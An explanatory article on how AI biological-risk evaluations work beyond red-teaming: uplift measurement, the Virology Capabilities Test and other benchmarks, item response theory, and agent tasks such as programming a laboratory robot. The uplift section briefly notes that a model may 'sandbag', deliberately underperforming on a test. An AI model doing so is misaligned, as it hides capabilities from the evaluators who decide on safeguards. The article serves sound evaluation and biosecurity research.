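# Measuring biological risk from AI systems by methods other than red-teaming

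## What a biological-risk evaluation tries to measure

A biological-risk evaluation is a test, or a structured estimate, of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes serious biological harm more likely. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research organizations also run their own. Many cover large language models (LLMs), which are general-purpose models trained mainly on text, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Others cover biological tools, which are specialized models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. The results inform decisions about safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks based on thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, such as trained refusals,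 filters or restricted access. Nearly everything in the field is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. For example, advice that helps a student fix a failed experiment could also help someone who intends harm.

Evaluators cannot observe the harm itself, because biological attacks are too rare to count and nobody may stage one to see how much a model helps. They instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless but stand in for dangerous ones. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, carry out a common procedure with safe materials. They reasoned that a malicious actor might need similar procedures.

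A proxy task is useful only if results on it predict results on the dangerous task, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that they often may not. They propose scoring tasks for similarity and trusting a proxy only if results on it predict results on neighboring tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the prediction accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in data not used to fit it. This threshold is modest, and because the data do not include the dangerous task itself, predicting results on that task is still an extrapolation.

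The choice of task also limits what an evaluation measures. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of people working with AI. One pointed out that a study has to pick a particular route to harm, and that finding no effect on that route does not rule out the others. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ.

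### Misuse, accidents and two kinds of model

Biological harm can be deliberate or accidental. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" for the prevention of deliberate or unauthorized creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for accidental exposure, release or harm in legitimate research. Published assessments have mostly dealt with deliberate misuse, as Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman point out in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They note that laboratory accidents are frequent, while misuse is rarer but often more severe. AI may lead to more accidents by drawing more people into ambitious work, including what they call "gray zone" actors: hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories whose intentions are benign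 or ambiguous. A trial that measures whether a model helps a would-be attacker does not estimate how many accidents will follow when more well-meaning people attempt harder experiments.

The risk also depends on the kind of AI. An LLM that explains, plans and troubleshoots may spread existing skills to people who lack them, while a biological tool may let experts design things they couldn't before. Ho and Berg (2025) made roughly this distinction in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, their review of eight AI companies' evaluations for the research group Epoch AI. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) calls the two effects "lowering barriers to entry" and "raising the ceiling of harm".

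That distinction has since become less clear. AI agents, which are LLM-based systems that plan and use software with some autonomy, can now choose biological tools and begin to operate them, according to tests by the research organization RAND cited by the Frontier Model Forum. A novice might therefore use specialist software through an agent, and an expert might use an agent to chain several programs together. Agents and biological tools may have capabilities together that neither shows alone, which is a problem for ratings such as the Global Risk Index, which grades biological tools individually.

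### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability, uplift and risk are easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone would use it for harm. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Risk is the chance of serious real-world harm, weighted by its severity.

Inferring uplift from capability requires three assumptions. The first is that users can get the help the model is able to give, which means asking sensible questions, noticing wrong answers and getting past any refusals. The second is that they could not have found the same help with a search engine, and the third is that lack of knowledge was what held them back. The third assumption is shaky for laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which a beginner becomes able to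 do the work by hand. While they were designing their study, an earlier version of the AI repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Chan and colleagues report that in a later randomized trial with 153 participants, access to LLMs from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

Ho and Berg write that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. But a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators made a serious effort at elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes how developers look for the upper limit of a model's abilities by testing it before they add safeguards and by using extra training, careful prompts and supporting software.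 Vaccaro and colleagues add that a model may "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test.

Estimating risk from uplift requires further assumptions about the world. Someone must want to cause harm and try to do it, they must have a laboratory and materials, and the step that AI makes easier must be one that was holding them back. Chan and colleagues write that risk depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to tools and materials, and the safeguards in place, as well as on capability. They also recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for different kinds of user. A lone actor may gain information and still fail at the laboratory work. A state program is already highly capable and may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more there because the program has the staff and equipment to exploit it.

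Ho and Berg report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it wrote that it was "not sure" how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also found substantial uncertainty about how much AI capabilities increase real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making biological weapons, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

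### Uplift in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference (30 − 20) and 1.5 as a ratio (30 ÷ 20). The ratio is also 1.5 for a rise from 2% to 3%, a difference of one point, and for a rise from 60% to 90%, a difference of thirty points. Evaluators therefore need to state the baseline against which they compare a score, which is either the result without AI or the result of human experts. The choice of baseline also affects what the comparison measures. Beating experts on a written test shows that a model is capable, but does not by itself show that it helps anyone.

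Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units, which they argue allows comparison between studies. This seems too optimistic, because the three invented cases have the same ratio but describe very different situations. Chan and colleagues also advise against directly comparing uplift estimates from studies that range from written tests to laboratory work.

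Ratios are also hard to interpret at the extremes. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, one lucky success with AI would have the same effect. When scores cannot exceed 100%, a high baseline limits the ratio. With a baseline of 25%, for example, the ratio cannot exceed 4. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set its level of concern at five times the baseline in a 2025 trial where the baseline was 25%. Taken literally, that would require a score of 125%. The threshold may have made sense on a scale with no upper limit, but Anthropic had not published the scale.

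A high baseline can hide uplift. If 95% of the comparison group finishes a task, a model can raise the completion rate by at most five percentage points. At Los Alamos, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it finished on the first attempt. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, or a ratio of 3, but with ten participants the result was not statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues still judged the task too easy, because volunteers without AI could mostly complete it with expert help when they were stuck. They recommend choosing tasks that very few people can complete unaided and stating a threat model, which describes the actor, their motives and their resources, and so determines what counts as success.

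Studies differ in what they count as "without AI". Some studies described in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues allowed the comparison group only basic internet search, while others allowed human experts or other software. The baseline also shifts as everyday tools improve. Suppose the share of people who complete the invented task without the model under test rises from 20% to 25%. If 30% still complete it with the model, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2, even though people with the model are as able as before. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a large change in absolute ability goes unnoticed as the reference point gradually rises.

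The term "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how different organizations define it. RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, applies it to changes between model versions. The paper proposes a plain sentence that every trial should be able to fill in, stating the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison, and the period of the study.

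Measuring how much AI helps with one step of a project is not enough to determine the risk. Suppose a project has two independent steps, and AI raises a person's chance of completing one from 20% to 30% while the chance of completing the other stays at 5%. The chance of completing both rises from 1% to 1.5%. The relative increase is still 50%, but the absolute increase is half a percentage point instead of ten. If the person cannot complete the second step at all, AI does not improve their chance of completing the project. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt the project, which no trial measures.

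### Red-teaming and the other methods

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024) sorts evaluations by method and by subject. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators can easily rerun on the next model. Controlled studies compare people who have a model with people who have other resources, either on computer-based tasks or in a wet lab, where they handle biological materials. Red-team exercises are "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive evaluations" in which people, usually experts, probe a model for harmful help, often by simulating an attack, and gauge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. The subjects tested are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of research processes.

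Red-teaming is good at finding problems that nobody thought to test for. An expert can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow, and can try to get past a safeguard as a determined user would. The Frontier Model Forum values red-teaming for exploring new risks and for deciding which ones to measure systematically afterward.

The same freedom makes the results hard to repeat. Two teams will ask different questions, differ in skill, and may stop at different points. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that exercises typically end once harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. Red-teamers also rarely check what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search, so they don't measure the uplift. Paskov and colleagues similarly object that the method often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and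 effect reliably.

Developers make matters worse by often publishing only a few lines on a red-team exercise. They have a reason to say little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that publicity about how AI might assist an attack could increase the risk being studied. Reports on other methods also leave out details. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees could not tell from developers' reports of uplift studies whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Red teams lack a baseline more out of habit than necessity, since nothing prevents them from adding a comparison group. RAND did so in a study published in 2024, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as both a red-team exercise and a controlled study.

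The other methods give up some of that freedom so that a second group can check the answer, and each suits a narrower question. In its survey of earlier work, *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals, distinguishes between what models know or can produce, whether they respond to a request, and changes in human performance. Tests of safeguards are the least settled. As Sudarshan and Luca Righetti write in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

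| Question | Method | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| What does a model know? | Question sets | Observed |
| What can it carry out? | Agent tasks | Observed, on proxy tasks |
| Does it help people? | Controlled trials with a comparison group | Observed, on proxy tasks |
| Do safeguards work? | Refusal tests and attempts to get past safeguards | Observed, for the requests and attacks tried |
| How much likelier does harm become? | Expert forecasts and probability models | Estimated, not observed |

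## The Virology Capabilities Test and other question sets

Developers rely heavily on question sets. In a June 2025 review, Ho and Berg found that automatically marked sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The public sets that came up most often were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and LAB-Bench. VCT is the hardest of the three and the closest to laboratory practice.

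### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, published VCT in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. The original version has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, especially finding out why an experiment went wrong. Many include an image. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material, so the test is a written proxy task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that dozens of expert virologists created the questions. According to Ho and Berg, the writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet. Many questions draw on tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up at work and rarely write down.

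Evaluators can present the questions in several formats. SecureBio recommends one called multiple-response, in which the model sees a list of statements and must select every correct one and no incorrect ones. There is no partial credit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model whose weights anyone can download, gives the rule as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

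Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Five statements allow 32 selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary question with five options and one answer.

The expert baseline comes from virologists who answered questions in the same format, with internet access and only in their own sub-areas. They averaged 22.1%. Because each expert answered only some of the questions, SecureBio also compares a model with each expert on that expert's own questions, in case some experts received a harder selection. The announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% and did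 better than 94% of the experts on their own questions.

Specialists with a search engine averaged only 22.1%, partly because they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get the mark. Suppose, for simplicity, that every question had five statements and that a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That virologist would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%. One who judged each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is almost three times as high, although the gap on any single statement is only 16 percentage points. Ho and Berg also note that some of the questions are so specialized that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, so an expert who loses a mark may simply disagree with the person who wrote the question.

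### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The highest published scores have risen by about 15 percentage points since o3. TakeoverBench, an independent site that tracks AI benchmarks, lists results up to late 2025 on its page *Biological weapons development*. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert on that expert's own questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. Later results come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and from Reflection AI.

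| Model release or test report | Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | Ho and Berg |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.2, text-only questions | 56.4% | Reflection AI |

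The last row comes from SecureBio's July 2026 revision of VCT, which has 279 questions, including 107 that need no image. Reflection AI used only those 107, on which experts scored 21.1%. Its model, Beam, scored 52%, tying for third among 13 open models. These figures are not directly comparable with scores on the full test, but they suggest that open models, which developers cannot restrict once people have downloaded them, are not far behind restricted ones in this kind of knowledge.

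Small differences between scores mean little. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run VCT to support newer models' reasoning settings. The update lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful differences in capability. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of only 0.3 points either way, after at least ten runs, but that margin reflects variation between runs, not the effect of using different software.

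Other details of the setup can lower a score without any change in what the model knows. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, which made clear answers look missing, so it removed the sign before marking. Refusals can have a larger effect. Reflection AI counts them as wrong answers on VCT, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about human pathogens. To avoid refusals, Anthropic took several of its biological scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version of the model that had no safeguards against harmful requests.

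Readers can allow for such choices only if developers disclose them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, uses VCT as a case study of how methods vary. Private question sets are even harder to interpret. According to the paper, the report on Claude Opus 4 described a 33-question set on biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or something more demanding. The paper argues that publishing a single example question would help a great deal while keeping most of the benefits of secrecy.

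### WMDP, LAB-Bench and saturation

WMDP and LAB-Bench have different purposes from VCT. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 1,273 multiple-choice questions in its biology section. It was designed to support research on "unlearning", techniques that remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Questions for that purpose need to cover that knowledge, but they don't need to resemble laboratory problems. Ho and Berg found many of WMDP's questions closer to a science quiz.

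FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, designed LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a useful assistant to biologists, not to measure dangerous abilities. Its sections cover tasks such as interpreting figures, working with biological sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For the protocol section, FutureHouse introduced errors into published protocols and had models look for them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also point out that someone intending harm could look up the correct protocol and would not need to find the error.

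Both sets were largely saturated by mid-2025, meaning that models scored too high to be distinguished by their results. Ho and Berg plotted results on eleven public sets or sections of sets. Models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023, but about two years later they had clearly passed most of them and were approaching perfect scores. Of the three most common sets, only VCT was not largely saturated.

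A model can outscore the experts on VCT without saturating it, though developers have sometimes treated the two as equivalent. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models described VCT as saturated because the models had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was still 43.8% and they found it implausible that errors made half of the questions unanswerable. VCT was not saturated in 2025, but whether it is now is less clear, because several leading models score between 54% and 59%, and a software update can move a score by three or four points. VCT may be becoming less useful for ranking the strongest models, even though they still miss about four questions in ten.

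The expert baseline is also much less useful as a warning level than it once was. Anthropic still calls a VCT score notable if it reaches this baseline of 0.221, and uses the test as one of many inputs when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. But o1 was already well above the baseline in December 2024, and any leading model will now exceed it, so another score above it adds almost no information.

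SecureBio has responded by building more tests. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods, and its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. A fourth set, World-Class Biology, has 96 free-response questions on knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with PhDs averaged below 14% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. Models still have some room to improve on this set, but harder questions are not necessarily more relevant to every threat. Specialist knowledge is of little use to a beginner stuck on a routine procedure, so the set is more relevant to whether AI could help people who are already experts.

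### What high and low scores show

Ho and Berg consider low scores reassuring and high scores ambiguous. This makes sense if answering well on paper is necessary for giving useful help but does not guarantee it. A model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment from a clear written description is unlikely to help a novice whose own experiment has failed. But even a high-scoring model might be of little use, because question sets leave out much of the complexity of real work. AI experts disagree about how much this omission matters.

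A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one, as some invented figures show. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model could help a novice substantially. Suppose also that 95% of models that could help would score high, as would half of those that could not. A low score would then lower the evaluator's estimate to about 9%, while a high score would raise it only to about 66%.

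VCT was meant to fix this weakness. If its questions capture practical know-how, models that would be useless in practice should rarely do well on it. If only 20% of unhelpful models scored high, instead of half, a high score would raise the evaluator's estimate to about 83%. Ho and Berg partly agree. They consider VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench, and they think that beating experts on it makes it somewhat more credible that a model could help an amateur. Models also score higher on VCT when they answer in their own words than when they select from a list of statements, so their scores do not depend on having the right answer in front of them.

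But a written test can test only know-how that someone can put into words. Ho and Berg distinguish this from "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill acquired by doing the work. They suspect that skeptics exaggerate the importance of physical skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory. Even so, VCT cannot measure whether a model's advice makes up for a lack of practice. The test also leaves out some of the work a user would have to do, because an expert has already picked out and described the relevant details of the failed experiment.

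Given the reply, a high VCT score is stronger evidence than a high WMDP score, but it still doesn't measure uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the observation that, despite rising scores, it is unclear whether novices do better with a model than with the internet alone. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, LLMs from mid-2025 brought no significant improvement, although o3 was already beating most virologists on VCT by then. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule this out either.

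### Finding the questions that still separate models

An average score treats every question alike, including those that every recent model gets right. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead examined which questions are still informative. They wanted to know what benchmark data can show about new AI capabilities. They mainly used item response theory, a set of statistical methods best known from educational testing, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions at the same time.

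A common textbook version gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The number a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. The analyst records who got which questions right, and a computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit those results, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard. For multiple-choice tests, a longer version of the formula adds a minimum chance of success from guessing, which would be about 25% for a question with four options.

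School arithmetic shows how this works. Take two pupils, one with an ability of 0 and one with an ability of 2, and three questions with invented values:

| Question | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Weaker pupil's chance | Stronger pupil's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 1.5 | −4 | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| A long division | 1.5 | 1 | 18% | 82% |
| A confusingly worded problem | 0.2 | 1 | 45% | 55% |

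A teacher learns almost nothing from the addition about which pupil is better, because both will get it right. The long division separates them well. The third question is as hard as the long division, but getting it right depends largely on how a pupil happens to read it. Statisticians measure how useful a question is at a given level of ability by its "information", which in this version equals a² × P × (1 − P). For the weaker pupil, the long division provides about sixty times as much information as the addition. Information also depends on who takes the test, so the addition would be useful in a class of five-year-olds, just as many biology questions were useful for testing the models of 2023.

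Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, but that a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are mainly on difficult tasks that they have theoretical reasons to consider relevant to real-world risks. An overall score can hide such gains. Suppose a set has 80 questions that every model answers correctly and 20 that older models always miss. A new model that answers half of those 20 correctly raises the overall score only from 80% to 90%, even though the score on the harder questions rises from 0% to 50%.

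Item response theory is a better way to read old question sets than comparing averages, and it gives evaluators a reason to keep a set even when its overall score is high. But it identifies the questions that separate models, which are not necessarily the ones that matter for harm. Ellison and colleagues used a separate classification of the tasks to interpret the results, and the link to real-world risk remains theoretical. Refusals also complicate this kind of analysis, because a capable model's refusal counts as a failure and makes the question look harder than it is.

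### Choosing questions from the threat

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, December 2025) changes how evaluators choose questions. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues argue that earlier sets cover many topics without showing how the answers fit together. They give the example of a model that answers only 25% of a test's questions correctly. If those correct answers together explain how to complete one dangerous task, the low score understates the risk. A low average is therefore reassuring only if the model's knowledge is also patchy within each task.

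The opposite error can occur when ten or twenty questions depend on the same underlying skill, because one improvement in a model then counts many times. Standard item response theory does not solve this problem, because it assumes that answers are independent once ability is taken into account. Ackerman and colleagues also object that existing question sets do little to distinguish between actors, although a state program and a small group would want different kinds of help. They add that some parts of an attack are not biological, so a test of biology alone will miss them.

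Their alternative starts with the threat and breaks it down into five levels: broad categories of activity, elements of each category, specific tasks, the queries an actor might have about each task, and the exact prompts to give a model. Evaluators can trace any answer back to the task it would serve and add up results at any level. The researchers aim to use prompts that ordinary search tools cannot answer, so that the set measures what a model adds to existing sources. The first version covers only bacterial threats.

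*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the resulting 1,010 prompts on an unnamed open model. The prompts call for long, open-ended answers and have no answer key, so a computer could not mark the answers. Fifteen experts in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated 942 of them on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how much danger it would pose to the public. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers, which works out at about three to six ratings per answer.

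These ratings address some of the questions that a percentage of correct answers leaves open, but they lack much of what makes question sets attractive. Rating a new model means recruiting experts again, and a different panel might rate the same answers differently. The ratings also reflect experts' judgments of how dangerous an answer would be, rather than what anyone managed to do with it. Choosing the tasks involves guesswork too. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who develops such benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so designers have to rely on past cases and deduction.

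## ABC-Bench and tests of AI agents on biology tasks

A model that correctly answers questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. To test this, evaluators can give the model a goal and software such as a programming environment and web search, then let it work until it submits a program, an analysis or another finished product. The model has to choose the steps itself, but it can run its code, read any error messages and try again.

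A score on such a task depends on both the model and the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A low score could therefore mean that the model is weak at biology, that it is weak at programming, or that the harness is poor. *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports that giving models a tool interface triggered refusals that disappeared when the tools were removed, and that coding tools sometimes made results worse on tasks requiring a lot of reasoning. The paper concludes that agent benchmarks in biology do not, by default, separate knowledge from skill with tools. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise distinguishes tests of a model from tests of a configured system.

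Agent tasks are closer to real work than written questions are, but most still take place entirely on a computer. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* places them in the same broad tier of evidence as multiple-choice exams because both estimate an underlying capability.

### Programming a laboratory robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark. Each of its three tasks stands in for one step toward obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. One is to design short pieces of DNA that will join together correctly. Another concerns the screening of DNA orders, and models generally did worse on it than on the other two. In the third, which is harmless in itself, the agent writes a Python program that makes a liquid-handling robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method.

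Software grades the robot program by checking whether it calculates the right volumes, loads the right equipment, and moves and incubates the liquids correctly. A program that meets every criterion scores 1, and one that meets only some earns partial credit. Each model attempts the task ten times, and its score is the average.

Partial credit makes these scores harder to interpret than VCT scores, which count only fully correct answers. If there were four equally weighted criteria, for example, a model could average 0.75 by writing three perfect programs for every one that failed every criterion, or by missing the same criterion every time, in which case none of its programs might work.

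The human experts had a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Liu and colleagues also required at least one year of molecular biology work and two years of Python programming. Experts had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. The researchers enforced the ban on AI with screenshots and by comparing submissions with model-written answers. They also corrected simple errors in the experts' code, such as wrong indentation, before marking it.

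| Robot task | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 |
| Nine human experts | 0.20 |

Six of the eight models scored above every expert, and the other two were at the 90th percentile. The nine experts' scores varied widely. Their average has a standard error of 0.09, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.27, larger than the average. Since scores can't fall below zero, most experts probably scored very low while a few did much better. On all three tasks, every model that did not refuse beat the median expert.

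This comparison probably makes the experts look weaker than they are. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models most consistently outpaced them at programming. For the two design tasks, a biologist would normally use dedicated software or work by hand instead of writing a program. Liu and colleagues recommend letting experts use their usual tools in future, even if the models have different ones. They also suspect that early feedback would have led some experts to spend more time checking their work. The pay, $200 for five hours, may have mattered too. The results are good evidence that agents can write this kind of program, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than a specialist does.

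Two models already have perfect scores on the robot task, so it is becoming saturated. Harder questions written by experts would help only for a while. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that once models surpass the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers for a test. It suggests tasks that people cannot do but can check, such as predicting the results of new experiments.

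### Running the programs in a laboratory

A program can pass automatic checks and still fail on a real machine, so in June 2025 SecureBio tested programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini, then among the leading models, on a physical robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, told it where the materials were and sent it webcam photographs of the robot. When a program would not load, the assistant passed on the error message and asked for a correction, but did not edit the program. The researchers ran the experiment three times, and sequencing confirmed that the robot had joined the DNA each time.

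The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because it often didn't check its work in the simulator, although it could have, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept reporting errors to it until the program loaded. Most of the errors were in details such as the exact name of a piece of equipment, and the model consistently fixed them after one message. A low score on the simulated version may therefore underestimate what the model can do with a little help from a person who doesn't need to understand the code.

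Three successes are too few to estimate reliability, though. A model whose programs worked half the time would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers also used harmless DNA and a commercial kit, and a person set up the equipment. The experiment confirms that the program can work, but does not measure whether a novice could do the rest. SecureBio writes that its findings do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon.

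### Interpreting experimental data

Programming a well-documented robot mostly means following known rules. Interpreting experimental results requires more judgment, and agents are much less reliable at it. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, tests whether agents can work out a specific biological property from data in published studies of viruses, bacteria and toxins. The benchmark, from the company LatchBio, has 111 evaluations, each with a single answer that software can mark. The researchers tested 22 pairings of a model and a harness and ran each evaluation three times per pairing, for 7,326 runs in total.

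The best configuration was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with an "endpoint pass rate" of 50.3%. The average was 37.6%. The endpoint pass rate leaves out refusals:

Endpoint pass rate = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

Wang and colleagues calculate this for each evaluation and average the results. They leave out refusals because a model cannot show what it can do on a task it refuses, and because refusing is sometimes the right response to dual-use work. This choice determines which configuration ranks first. Opus 5 got 42% of all its attempts right and 41% wrong, and refused the other 17%. If refusals count as failures, its score falls to 42.3%. That puts it behind xAI's Grok 4.6, which scored 44.1% in xAI's own harness, because Grok refused less than 1% of the time.

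Counting refusals as failures shows what users will get from the model as released. To estimate what the model could do without safeguards, it is better to exclude refusals, but this assumes that the model would have done about as well on the tasks it refused as on those it attempted. The results give reason to doubt that assumption. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on one group of tasks in one harness and 58% in another, because in the first it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no simple correction for refusals, and recommend reading the scores alongside tests designed to measure refusals.

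Many of the examined failures were failures of scientific judgment. In one case, two kinds of measurement conflicted, and the right decision was to wait for another experiment before rejecting a possible treatment. Nearly every agent rejected it anyway. Opus 5 got all eight of its attempts wrong, even though it often named the missing experiment. Only GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models overall, consistently waited. In another case, some measurements were far noisier than others. Agents that accounted for the error in each measurement did well, while those that applied one fixed cutoff mistook noise for a real effect.

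LatchBio built the benchmark around mistakes it had seen agents make, so the tasks are deliberately hard, and a pass rate of 50% does not mean that agents get half of all such problems right. Coverage is also uneven, as 87 of the 111 evaluations are based on laboratory measurements and only eight require agents to work from sequences. The skill being tested is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and Wang and colleagues mainly want to know whether agents could help interpret a new variant during an outbreak. The low scores are bad news for that purpose but mildly reassuring about misuse, at least where misuse would depend on interpreting ambiguous data without an expert.

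### Scientists carrying out a model's proposals

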